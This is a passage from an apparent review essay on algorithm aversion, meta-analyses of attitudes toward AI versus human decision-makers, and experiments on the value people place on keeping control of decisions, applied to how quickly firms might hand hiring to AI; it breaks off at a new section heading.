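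Experts took even less advice. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security, mostly as government employees or contractors. Both groups guessed the man's weight and estimated the probability of three events, including Britain beginning the formal process of leaving the European Union by mid-2017. The online participants gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice, while the experts heavily discounted both. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the experts were less accurate than the online participants when it came from an algorithm.

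The finding of lost accuracy rests on only three forecasts, and in one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened. The finding that experts resist advice is more secure, but it is weak evidence of a special dislike of algorithms, because the experts discounted human advice too. If professional confidence causes the resistance, a firm could see less of it as experienced managers retire and are replaced by people who have always worked with the program. Reliance would then grow as skill declined, even if no individual changed her mind, which is consistent with the argument for gradual disempowerment.

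### Why people reject an algorithm in one experiment and favor it in another

Logg and colleagues consider their results consistent with those on aversion, because their participants knew nothing about the algorithm's record. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were willing to choose a model they had not yet seen make a mistake. In hiring, a manager sees only some of a program's mistakes. She notices when a recruit leaves after a month, but never learns how the applicants she rejected would have done. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to use algorithms more willingly where errors go unseen. If so, people may cede decisions fastest in the fields where they are least able to tell when to overrule the algorithm.

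Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people who had seen no earlier forecasts. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. People who reject an algorithm in favor of themselves may therefore be showing overconfidence rather than a preference for human judgment in general.

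People could be more reluctant to drop a forecast if they have already put work into it. *Not So Averse After All* (Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz, 2025) argues that the usual choice experiment exaggerates aversion for this reason. Participants study the data, produce a forecast that feels like their own, and must then abandon it for one whose reasoning they cannot see. Kotzian and colleagues instead gave practitioners two ready-made forecasts, one from a person and the other from either an algorithm or a second person. The practitioners used these to prepare their own forecast for a superior, which is closer to the work of a senior manager, who often combines other people's figures. They showed very little aversion to the algorithm.

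Participants still showed a subtler bias. An algorithm had to outperform its rival by much more than a human forecaster did before they noticed that it had the better record. They also relied more on a person they believed to be better, but not on an algorithm they believed to be better. Trust in the source did not affect how much they used it. Explaining the forecast helped a little, and about equally for people and algorithms. An accurate program could therefore spread slowly even if nobody dislikes it, because its users fail to notice or act on its accuracy.

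The firm can also influence how attached a manager becomes to her own view. In the experiment on adjustment, Dietvorst and colleagues showed some participants the model's forecast before they made their own. These participants ended up 8.2 points away from it on average, compared with 18.7 points for those who forecast without seeing it. Dietvorst and colleagues suspect that people anchor on the number they see first. A company that shows its managers the score before they open an applicant's file might therefore lead them to rely on it more, without taking any right away from them.

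### The type of task and what is at stake

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), whose work Antoniou (2025) reviews in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found that people say they trust algorithms less with tasks that seem to require intuition or opinion, such as recommending jokes, than with tasks that can be measured. This is hard to reconcile with the dating experiment, in which participants followed an algorithm's advice more than other people's on a very personal question. The results may differ because Castelo and colleagues asked about trust in imagined situations, while Logg and colleagues measured how people used advice they were given. Hiring involves both kinds of task, since a firm can measure how long recruits stay but must judge whether they are good colleagues.

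People also seem less willing to use an algorithm when the decision is serious. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 German students to imagine running a business that provides a service. They could leave the work to human experts, who succeeded 60% of the time, or to an algorithm, which succeeded 70% of the time. Participants drew a playing card to find out whether the service succeeded, and earned €4 if it did. The odds and payment were the same whatever the service. When it involved driving passengers, reading medical scans or assessing criminal cases, 51% chose the algorithm, compared with 71% when it involved dating, recipes or weather forecasts.

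Filiz and colleagues had expected the opposite, since people should take more care to choose the better option when more is at stake. They call the result the "tragedy of algorithm aversion". It fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will cede consequential decisions last. However, Narayanan and Kapoor think caution is justified because errors are harmful, whereas these participants chose the option they knew would fail more often.

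The stories also differed in whether computers already do the task routinely, as they do in weather forecasting. Participants were somewhat more willing to use the algorithm for such tasks, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. With 143 people and six stories, it is difficult to separate the effect of familiarity from that of seriousness. Resistance to AI in medicine and criminal justice should fade as its use becomes routine if the cause is unfamiliarity, but it could last if the cause is the seriousness of the decisions. Filiz and colleagues also mention a study by Renier and others in which the magnitude of the consequences had no effect on aversion.

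### Feedback, pay and the hope of a perfect forecast

Watching an algorithm fail makes people avoid it, but longer experience may have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment, Filiz and others gave participants feedback after every decision to study how aversion declines over time. Antoniou also describes an experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) in which information about an algorithm's performance made participants rely on it more, but still too little. Participants in the 2015 experiments watched at most 15 forecasts before making a single choice. People who choose repeatedly and see what each choice earns them have more chance to discover that they are losing money. One-shot experiments may therefore overstate how long resistance lasts in jobs where people see results quickly.

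The way people are paid can raise or lower their reliance on algorithms. In one of their 2015 studies, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for every forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth, some for every forecast within 20, and some according to their average error. Those with the 20-percentile target were less likely to choose the model than the others. The easier target had made them more confident in themselves without changing their confidence in the model. By the same logic, a manager told only to avoid terrible hires would rely more on her own judgment than one whose bonus depends on precise predictions.

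When people only want returns, they may hardly care who produces them. In a paid experiment that Antoniou also reviews, Germann and Merkle (2023) found that investors had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm as their financial intermediary and looked mainly at investment returns.

People might also prefer human forecasters because they hope for an exceptionally good forecast. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, who found that people accept humans' more variable accuracy for a better chance of a very good forecast, especially in uncertain settings. Antoniou reports that Dietvorst and Bharti attribute this to diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each additional point of error bothers people less than the one before.

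This could favor the less accurate forecaster. Suppose, for example, that disappointment grows with the square root of the error. A program that is always 9 points off causes a disappointment of 3. A manager who is exactly right half the time and 25 points off the other half has a larger average error, 12.5 points, but causes an average disappointment of only 2.5. People who feel this way would keep choosing the manager even if they knew both average errors.

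This account doesn't explain the earlier airline studies, in which participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right. But if it holds elsewhere, people in uncertain fields such as hiring will be slow to accept algorithms even as average accuracy improves. People could accept an algorithm much faster in a field where it was nearly perfect.

### Answers from language models

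Nearly all of these experiments used simple models or averages. People may react differently to a language model because, as Irlenbusch points out, it has fluency and humanlike cues that a scoring tool lacks.

Antoniou tested whether people mark down an answer because a chatbot gave it. In March 2025, 349 people in the UK judged whether the answers to five multiple-choice questions about economics were correct, and earned £0.50 for each accurate judgment. Some participants believed the answers came from academic economists, some believed they came from AI chatbots, and some had no information about the source. Every group saw the same answers, three right and two wrong.

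Participants did not judge the economists' answers more favorably than the chatbots', either on questions with a clear mathematical answer or on questions that required more judgment. However, the study could have missed a modest bias on the mathematical questions, because Antoniou set out in advance to rule out only differences larger than about three quarters of an answer out of five. Participants were also checking someone else's answer and had none of their own to give up, which removes one of the main sources of aversion. Still, their task resembles that of a manager who reviews recommendations, and such a manager might approve a chatbot's about as readily as a colleague's.

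### Short sessions, small stakes and no employer

The participants in all these experiments had little to lose. In the admissions task, people would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model, compared with $1.38 by relying on themselves. In the airline task, the difference was about 20 cents. The students who preferred the human expert gave up an expected €0.40. A bad hire costs a firm far more, but it is unclear whether higher stakes would increase reliance on algorithms. A manager with more money at risk has a stronger reason to use the better forecaster, yet the students avoided the algorithm most when the imagined consequences were serious.

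The algorithms were weak by current standards, so the results probably overstate how much people would resist a better system. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people would choose an algorithm after watching it perform if its advantage were large enough, for instance if it predicted every outcome exactly, but they don't know how large the advantage would have to be. Even a model that made about half as much error as the participants lost support after participants saw it perform.

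A more basic problem is that the experiments were too short to estimate how fast people cede decisions. The admissions experiment took 20 minutes, and the experiment that came closest to observing a gradual handover had two rounds in one sitting. It can show that letting people adjust an algorithm's output makes them more willing to delegate a few minutes later, but a manager's willingness after a year with the program could be quite different.

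Irlenbusch treats laboratory and online experiments as good evidence of why people rely on AI, but less certain evidence of how much they will rely on it outside the experiments. One reason for caution is that participants worked alone, with no colleagues who might think less of them for following a machine and no employer who could insist on it. Kotzian and colleagues came closest to including an employer by asking practitioners to forecast for an imaginary superior. The practitioners tended to assume this superior was more skeptical of algorithms than they were, but the assumption did not change how much they used algorithms. Participants in these experiments could nearly always turn the algorithm down, whereas a real superior can make a program hard to refuse for years.

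## Meta-analyses and the change in attitudes over time

A single experiment tests one kind of task on one group of people, so it is not surprising that some researchers find aversion and others appreciation. In a meta-analysis, researchers convert the results of many experiments into effect sizes and average them, giving more weight to more precise results. They can also compare experiments from different years, which is the closest experimental research comes to measuring how fast attitudes change.

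### A small average and a wide spread

Three large meta-analyses published in 2025 compared how people respond to AI and to humans in the same role. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found an average of *d* = −0.21 across 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found −0.15 across 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, divided 442 effect sizes from 163 studies by the kind of decision and found appreciation of 0.27 for one kind and aversion of −0.50 for the rest.

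The averages are small. A randomly chosen response to an AI is more favorable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 46% of the time at an average of −0.15, and about 36% of the time at −0.50.

Individual results vary far more than the averages suggest. Li and colleagues' effect sizes run from −2.04 to 1.53, and the middle half lie between about −0.43 and 0.26. Zehnle and colleagues' online analysis output, *Descriptive Statistics*, gives a prediction interval of −1.20 to 0.78, the range where the true effect in a new study should fall 95% of the time. If true effects follow a bell curve with that spread, people would prefer the AI in about a third of new settings. The slight aversion to AI in the average experiment is therefore a poor guide to any particular decision.

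The average effect has stayed negative in newer work. Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026) pooled 468 effect sizes on AI agents such as chatbots and recommendation algorithms, and found that customers responded less favorably when firms used them. These meta-analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than one would expect from the number of effect sizes.

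### The kind of task and the human alternative

Qin and colleagues explain the mixture of aversion and appreciation with two conditions. People prefer an AI when they think that it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task does not require attention to individual circumstances. Otherwise, they prefer the human. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favor AI for fraud detection and sorting large datasets, and resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

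The effect of perceived capability depends on whether the task is personal. In their supplementary analyses, Qin and colleagues split the decisions at the median on each dimension. For impersonal tasks, the average was −0.70 where people thought AI less capable and 0.20 where they thought it more capable, a difference of 0.90. For personal tasks, the averages were −0.40 and −0.36, a difference of 0.04. A separate analysis with different dividing lines and eight outliers removed gives a difference of 0.74 for impersonal tasks and almost none for personal ones.

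If this is right, as AI improves, people will quickly become more willing to use it for tasks like fraud detection, but hardly more willing to use it for tasks like therapy. Hiring is harder to classify, because an applicant wants someone to recognize what is unusual about her, while a manager with two hundred files may see the first round of screening as sorting. The manager's view matters more, because the manager or her employer decides whether to use the program.

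People may also change their minds about what AI can personalize. Jackson Lu, one of Qin's co-authors, told MIT that people often see AI as impersonal and think it works by rote. But the newest experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2022, before most people had talked to a language model. Zehnle and colleagues found milder aversion to AI that recognizes a user's uniqueness (−0.13 versus −0.24), although chance could explain the difference.

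Qin and colleagues also tested rival explanations by having 13 people rate how analytical and how emotional each decision was, but the ratings did not predict when people would prefer AI. Zehnle and colleagues similarly found little difference between objective tasks (−0.19) and subjective ones (−0.26). The distinction Castelo and colleagues drew between measurable and intuitive tasks therefore seems less important than their experiments suggested.

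Who the human alternative is matters more. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of −0.27 when the alternative to the AI was an expert, and 0.01 when it was not. These figures suggest that if a firm replaced its experienced recruiters with novices, resistance to its hiring software could disappear even if no one's opinion of the software improved. However, different studies used different alternatives, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap.

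Some comparisons of this kind give different results in different meta-analyses, so a pattern that appears in only one deserves little weight. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body. Zehnle and colleagues found much more aversion to robots (−0.83) than to algorithms (−0.24), though they had only 13 effect sizes for robots.

### AI that advises and AI that acts

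More than one meta-analysis has found that people respond less favorably to AI that acts than to AI that advises. Li and colleagues classed an AI as advisory if it gave non-binding advice, and as performative if it carried out actions with little or no human intervention. They estimated how each of 22 study features is associated with *d*, holding the other 21 constant. Five of the estimates bear directly on handing over decisions. The last column of the table gives each one divided by the yearly trend, which is the number of years of average change it equals.

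| Feature of the study | Change in *d* | Standard error | Equivalent in years of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts instead of advising | −0.335 | 0.063 | 17 |
| People see the AI as more capable than humans | +0.475 | 0.125 | 24 |
| Participants receive extra rewards, for example for accuracy | +0.360 | 0.101 | 18 |
| Researchers measure behavior instead of attitudes | −0.266 | 0.071 | 13 |
| Study appeared one year later | +0.020 | 0.009 | 1 |

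Zehnle and colleagues found a similar gap using a different classification. The average was −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for AI with limited autonomy. Chugunova and Sele had suspected that people welcome algorithmic support but dislike giving up the decision, though they noted that few studies supported this. The pooled results give the idea stronger support. A firm that introduces its hiring program as an adviser should therefore expect little resistance at first, and more when it lets the program reject applicants by itself.

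The size of the difference between acting and advising is less certain. When Li and colleagues looked at the AI's role alone, without adjusting for other features, the difference was only −0.171, equal to about 9 years of the trend instead of 17.

Perceived capability could outweigh the reluctance to let AI act. Adding the two coefficients gives −0.335 + 0.475 = +0.14, so people would accept an AI that acts and seems better than a human about as readily as one that only advises and does not seem better. The sum assumes that capability matters equally for all tasks, which Qin and colleagues' results contradict for personal tasks, and only 21 of the 287 effect sizes involve an AI that people saw as more capable. Even so, the estimated penalty for acting is much larger than one year's change in attitudes but smaller than the effect of a visible improvement in performance. A new program that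 plainly beat the firm's recruiters could therefore quickly overcome a reluctance that would otherwise take many years to fade.

The estimate for incentives would also imply a faster handover, because firms often reward employees for results, but it is less reliable. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average was −0.16 in studies that gave participants a real incentive and −0.22 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

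### Judging advice and having to act on it

Researchers disagree about whether aversion to AI is stronger in people's behavior than in their attitudes. Li and colleagues estimate an effect of −0.266 for behavior after adjusting for other features. Without those adjustments, the averages are −0.17 for behavior and −0.12 for attitudes, and the difference is not statistically significant. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behavior, which gives Li and colleagues' estimate some support.

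In *Automated Versus Human Agents*, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) analyzed 943 effect sizes from 281,954 respondents and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Customers were skeptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms, but chose them and bought from them much as they would have with human staff.

Definitions may explain part of the conflict, since Li and colleagues count an intention to use AI as behavior, while Gelbrich and colleagues put intentions in a separate category. Of Li and colleagues' 287 effect sizes, 280 come from hypothetical scenarios, and people who say they would refuse to deal with a program may well use it when they encounter it. Gelbrich and colleagues studied customers, and a person who buys coffee from a robot delegates little decision-making to it. Their result is therefore better evidence that firms can replace staff without losing sales than that managers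 will let a program choose whom to hire.

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes another meta-analysis, which separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to follow it. Bystanders rated AI and human advice about equally, but decision-makers generally preferred human advice. For example, people rated an AI's health plan as highly as a human's but were more likely to adopt the human's plan. Antoniou's participants, who judged chatbots' answers without having to act on them, were closer to bystanders, and they also showed no preference for human experts.

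Opinion surveys may be a poor measure of how readily people hand decisions to AI, because respondents usually answer as bystanders. A survey could show that people regard AI as equal to human advisers even though they still prefer a human for their own decisions.

The preference for human advice also weakened when a decision seemed psychologically distant, for instance because it had little personal relevance. A manager who uses a program to screen job applicants is deciding about strangers, so she may mind the program less than they do. The directors who buy the program may mind even less, since they never meet the applicants. If so, the people with the most power to hand over decisions are also the least reluctant to do it. Li and colleagues found no overall difference between professional and consumer settings, but they did not separate the professionals who make decisions from the people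 those decisions affect.

### How long until the aversion disappears

If *d* starts at −0.15 and rises by 0.020 a year, as in Li and colleagues' trend, it reaches zero after 7.5 years (0.15/0.020). But the trend's standard error of 0.009 gives a 95% interval of about 0.002 to 0.038 a year, so *d* could reach zero in about 4 years at the faster rate or about 64 at the slower one.

These years are counted from the date of the average study, not from today. If the average study appeared in 2020, for example, the central estimate would put the crossing in 2027 or 2028, and the interval would run from 2024 to 2084. The 17-year estimate for the acting penalty is just as uncertain, ranging from 9 to about 140 years under the same interval for the trend.

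Attitudes also did not change steadily over time. *Descriptive Statistics* breaks down Zehnle and colleagues' average by period and by whether responses were cognitive (judgments such as how competent the AI is) or affective (feelings about it).

| Studies published | All responses | Cognitive | Affective | Behavioral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | – |
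| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020 onward | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

Overall aversion grew at first, then barely changed, and then fell sharply. Between the middle of the 2015–2019 period and the middle of the last period, it fell by about 0.07 a year, more than three times Li and colleagues' rate. If that continued, the remaining 0.12 would be gone in less than two years, but at the pace of the previous five years it would take about twelve years. The early figures are uncertain, since only 43 of the 440 effect sizes come from before 2015.

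People's judgments of AI have changed more than their willingness to use it. In the latest period, they rated AI about as competent as humans but still chose it less, with a behavioral average of −0.19.

*Not all AI is created equal*, from the business school Esade, reports that resistance has declined especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The published figures cannot confirm this, because they group all studies from 2020 onward together and the newest date from 2023. Experiments take time to run and publish, so most of those from 2022 and 2023 probably recorded attitudes from before people had used ChatGPT. Neither Zehnle and colleagues' data nor Qin and colleagues' can show how people respond to present-day AI agents.

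The kinds of experiment that researchers run also change over time, which can produce a trend even if attitudes stay the same. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.40 for AI in social welfare and −0.12 for AI in operations and management. Suppose these attitudes never changed, but welfare fell from 80% of studies in one decade to 20% in the next, with management making up the rest. The average would rise from −0.34 to −0.18, and aversion would seem to have roughly halved. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting for other features of the studies, but they can adjust only for the features they recorded.

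The trend could reverse. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation in countries with low unemployment, and Lu's explanation is that people who fear being replaced are less likely to embrace AI. If AI put many people out of work, aversion might therefore grow again even as the systems improved. That would strengthen the case for a lasting human veto, because resistance would rise in response to the harm. But a comparison between countries is weak evidence for this, since countries with low unemployment differ from others in many ways. Qin and colleagues also found stronger aversion in countries with more education and internet use, which counts against the idea that people accept AI simply because they become familiar with digital technology.

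### Why zero aversion would not mean a full handover

Even a perfect forecast of *d* would not predict how many decisions people cede to AI, because *d* compares responses to AI with responses to a human. It would rise if people lost faith in human experts, even if they thought no better of AI. A *d* of zero means people find the two equally acceptable, but they may be reluctant to rely on either.

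On average, people move less than halfway toward the advice they get. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 346 effect sizes from 17,296 people. They moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. A manager who treated a program exactly like a well-regarded colleague (*d* = 0) might therefore move only about halfway toward its score, and would still be making the decisions herself.

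A company can order its managers to follow an algorithm they are still averse to, and almost none of the experiments could measure this. Only 21 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 effect sizes come from field settings, and their average was −0.25, close to the −0.21 average for the rest.

Experiments that have people compare an AI with a human may make them seem more averse to AI than they would be at work. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of −0.38 in studies where each participant responded to both the AI and the human, compared with −0.19 where each saw only one. Qin and colleagues also found more appreciation when participants saw only one, although Li and colleagues found no difference. In many workplaces, a manager sees the program's score but has no colleague's opinion to compare it with.

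### How far a firm could change attitudes itself

Firms can reduce algorithm aversion without waiting for attitudes to change. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce it. The average intervention reduced aversion by 0.23, which is slightly more than the average aversion in Zehnle and colleagues' data and more than Li and colleagues' trend would produce in 11 years. Interventions that changed the setting in which people used the algorithm worked best, with an average effect of 0.55.

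These comparisons are rough. Researchers tend to test remedies where they expect strong aversion, so the same remedy might achieve less elsewhere, and an effect in an experiment may fade over months of work. A firm that combines several interventions also cannot expect to get the sum of their effects.

However, the methods that Capogrosso and colleagues consider most promising are inexpensive. They include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. The first could become more persuasive over time, because each manager who accepts the program adds to the number that the next one sees. Directors who watch their competitors could respond the same way, which would speed up the imitation that a fast handover mostly depends on. A union or regulator that wanted to slow the process could publicize the program's mistakes, since Dietvorst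 and colleagues found that people readily abandon an algorithm once they have seen it err.

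## Experiments on the wish to keep control of a decision

A manager could believe that a hiring program chooses better than she does and still want to choose for herself. Telling her how accurate the program is would then do little to change her decision, because she already believes it is better. The *control premium* is the expected payoff that a person gives up to keep a decision. Economists have measured it in money, which allows a very rough estimate of how long it could delay handing decisions to AI.

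The premium is hard to measure because people also have practical reasons to keep a decision. The manager may dislike the risk of delegating, expect the program to choose people who don't suit her, or overrate her own judgment.

### Putting a price on the right to decide

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the premium from most of these reasons with a two-part experiment. In the first part, a "principal" holds the right to carry out a project and can pass that right to an "agent". Whoever holds the right chooses between two versions of the project, one of which usually pays the principal more and the other the agent. That person also chooses and pays for an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds.

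The principal names the lowest effort at which she would let the agent decide. The agent has already chosen an effort privately, and he gets the decision if that effort is at least her minimum. Her best strategy is to name the effort at which she would be indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it, because if she names a higher one, she may keep a decision she would rather have handed over. If she simply chose whether to delegate, her choice would instead depend on how hard she expected the agent to work.

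In one of the ten versions of the game, success pays the principal 220 points under her preferred project and 190 under the agent's, while failure pays 100. An effort of *E* costs 0.01*E*² points. If she keeps the decision, she expects 100 + 1.2*E* − 0.01*E*² points, which peaks at 136 when *E* is 60. If the agent decides and puts in effort *e*, she pays nothing for it and expects 100 + 0.9*e*, which is also 136 when *e* is 40. A principal who cares only about her average earnings should therefore demand an effort of at least 40. If she demands at least 60, she delegates only when she expects at least 154 points from it, so her control premium is 18 points.

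She might also demand 60 because she dislikes risk or cares what the agent earns, so the second part of the experiment controls for these motives. Her choices in the first part define two lotteries. The control lottery is the gamble she faces if she keeps the decision, and the delegation lottery is the gamble she faces if she delegates and the agent's effort only just meets her minimum. Later in the session, she saw both lotteries with no mention of principals, agents or decisions, and stated the smallest sure payment she would accept instead of each, known as its *certainty equivalent*. The lotteries still affected another participant's earnings, so her attitudes to risk and to other people influenced both parts of the experiment.

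In the first part, she had treated the two options as equally good, but only one of them came with the right to decide. So

certainty equivalent of the control lottery + value of the decision right = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery.

The 69 principals, mostly students in Zurich, valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries on average. They would have valued the two equally if the right to decide had no value in itself. The premium was positive for 83% of the principals, and its average was positive in all ten versions of the game. The gap was smaller, at 7.1%, when Bartling and colleagues compared the lotteries' expected payoffs instead of their certainty equivalents.

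Neither superstition about luck nor loss aversion seems to explain the result. Most of the principals (91%) would pay nothing to roll the dice themselves, and people who were more averse to losses did not have a larger premium.

When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs, the premium roughly doubled too. This matters because a fixed premium of a few Swiss francs would be negligible in a decision worth millions. However, success in the example above paid only about 13 francs, or 26 in the doubled version, so the pattern may not hold for sums as large as a company's hiring budget.

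Evidence from large decisions is mostly anecdotal. Bartling and colleagues mention the 1998 plan to merge the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham, which would have been the largest merger up to that time. The plan collapsed because the top executives could not agree on who would decide what in the new company. The firms merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive retired, so the wish for control may have delayed the merger only until one person left.

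The premium was larger when the principal and the agent had similar interests. If people valued control as a way of imposing their will on others, we would expect the opposite. The result also means that when a program shares the manager's aims, she could have less practical reason to keep a decision but be no less attached to it.

### Replacing the agent with a bot

If people pay for control only to avoid being subject to another person, they might willingly give decisions to a machine. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested this by repeating the experiment with 274 principals in France and Japan and varying who the agent was. They distinguished three motives: *independence*, the wish not to be affected by someone else's decision; *power*, the wish to decide for another person or affect their earnings; and *self-reliance*,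 the wish to carry out one's own decision.

| Who decides if the principal delegates | Motives that could be present | Premium in France (points) | Premium in Japan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Independence, power, self-reliance | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| A bot, on behalf of a passive person | Power, self-reliance | 42.4 | 31.4 |
| A bot, with no other person involved | Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |

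Subtracting each row from the one above it isolates one motive. Independence was worth −1.1 points in France and −12.1 in Japan, and power was worth 5.9 and −9.5, none of which differs from zero at the usual 5% level. Self-reliance was worth 36.5 and 40.9 points, both clearly positive. The premium therefore remains when the rival is a bot, and in Japan it was about twice as large against a bot as against a person.

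Unlike a good hiring program, though, the bot chose its effort at random. The principals knew this, so they were in effect choosing between their own decision and a random one. Ferreira and colleagues ran further treatments to check whether people were merely avoiding randomness, and found no significant sign of it. The method also counts as self-reliance any apparent preference for control that remains when no other person is involved. If principals demanded too much effort because the game confused them, for example, their confusion would be counted as self-reliance.

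Ferreira and colleagues warn against concluding that people don't care about power. People may value power for the status and recognition it brings, which the experiment left out. A manager who gives up hiring decisions, for example, may lose status and recognition.

Neri and Rommeswinkel (2017) reached a different conclusion. In their experiment, principals stated, before making a choice, what they would pay to have it implemented. The premium seemed to reflect a wish for independence rather than for power or freedom of choice. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that once people have made a decision, the wish to see it carried out may displace the wish for independence. The motive matters for AI because a manager who wants independence from other people should find it easier to give up a decision to a program than to a colleague, while one who wants to rely on herself has no reason to prefer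 the program.

A little control might satisfy people's wish for self-reliance. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the 2-point adjustments that persuaded people to use the model may have been enough to make its forecasts feel like their own.

### Whether people would rather delegate to AI or to a person

Experiments with more capable algorithms also find that people delegate too little. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) varied how much participants earned for ceding control to an algorithm. The payment at which a participant switches measures how strongly they favor or resist the algorithm. Information about the algorithm's performance raised reliance, though not by enough, and had an effect even when ceding control cost participants more than trusting their own assessment.

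Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, compared delegation to AI with delegation to people. In two paid experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, each participant could delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew the agents performed better than they did, but they delegated more readily to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent algorithm aversion may be mainly a preference for making one's own decisions.

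This matters for organizations because most decisions in a large firm are already delegated. A director who has left hiring to a manager loses no further control by moving it to a program, and if she is like these participants, she may even prefer the program. The control premium would then slow only the handover of decisions that people still make themselves.

Surveys point the other way. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) presented nationally representative samples in six countries with ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred a human decision-maker. The respondents had nothing at stake in their answers, while the laboratory participants were paid according to how well they chose. But no laboratory participant risked anything serious, so it is unclear whether the director would behave like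 the participants or like the survey respondents.

Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, tested whether people who have to delegate a decision prefer to keep a veto. They gave 210 people £1 to invest through either an algorithm or a human expert. Each option had a predicted return of 3% or 21%, and some options let the participant approve or abort the investment. The predicted return strongly affected which option people preferred, but the right to abort had no significant effect.

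A final say mattered much more in dating than in investing. Another 210 people imagined that an algorithm or a human expert would choose a date for them. Having a final say over the algorithm's choice raised their preference for the algorithm by 1.7 points on a seven-point scale, while increasing its accuracy from 75% to 95% raised it by 1.3. The dating study was hypothetical, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a final say also had only a small effect in a hypothetical version of the investment study. People seem willing to give up a veto for little in return when they want only money and can easily tell which option offers more of it. Nobody in these studies could decide alone, so the studies measure the value of a veto but not the value of making the decision oneself.

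Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer report in *Trust in interactions with AI systems* that most participants who had to choose between lotteries were happy from the start to leave the choice to an algorithm that maximized the expected payoff. Fewer delegated to one designed to predict what they would have chosen themselves. In later rounds, participants tended to stick with their first decision about whether to delegate. If managers do the same, it matters a great deal whether the firm has the program switched on or off when they start the job.

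### Separating the premium from overconfidence

People may keep a decision because they will accept a worse result to stay in control, or because they overrate their own judgment and expect to do better by deciding themselves. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) separated these motives with a task in which skill was impossible. Fifty people repeatedly chose between two colored shapes, one of which was worth £10. The winning shape was random, so they were right half the time and could expect £5 per choice.

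After practicing alone, participants could delegate each choice to a new algorithm. They saw its success rate and fee. Delegating was the better option half of the time, but participants did it only 29% of the time. They failed to delegate in 47% of the cases where delegating was better, and delegated in only 5% of the cases where it was worse. These errors cost them an average of £0.71 per choice.

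On average, participants were indifferent between choosing for themselves and delegating to the algorithm only when its expected payoff, after its fee, reached £8.15. They were willing to give up £3.15 to make a choice worth £5. Overconfidence explains about a fifth of this premium. Participants thought they were right 57% of the time, and the premium fell to £2.50 when Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues calculated it from each person's own estimate instead of the true 50%. The premium was at least as large when a wrong choice lost £10 instead of earning nothing, which counts against the idea that people delegate unpleasant decisions to avoid regret.

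Participants seem to have known what they were doing, since their estimates of how often they had delegated correctly were accurate on average. Telling such people how much control costs them might not change their behavior. By contrast, in the hiring experiments by Dargnies and colleagues, feedback about their own mistakes made managers more willing to delegate. An experienced recruiter has more reason to believe in her own skill than someone guessing at shapes, so overconfidence is probably a bigger part of the problem in hiring. Overconfidence is also easier to correct than the wish for control, provided that someone records how her choices turned out.

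In an experiment by Owens and colleagues, described by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, participants could bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Given what they believed about their chances, they would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56% of the time. They did so 65% of the time and gave up between 8% and 15% of those earnings. Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose*, found that a majority of people value having a choice for its own sake, but a substantial minority would rather not have one. People in that minority might hand decisions to AI even before it is as good as they are.

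### An AI adviser, coach or delegate

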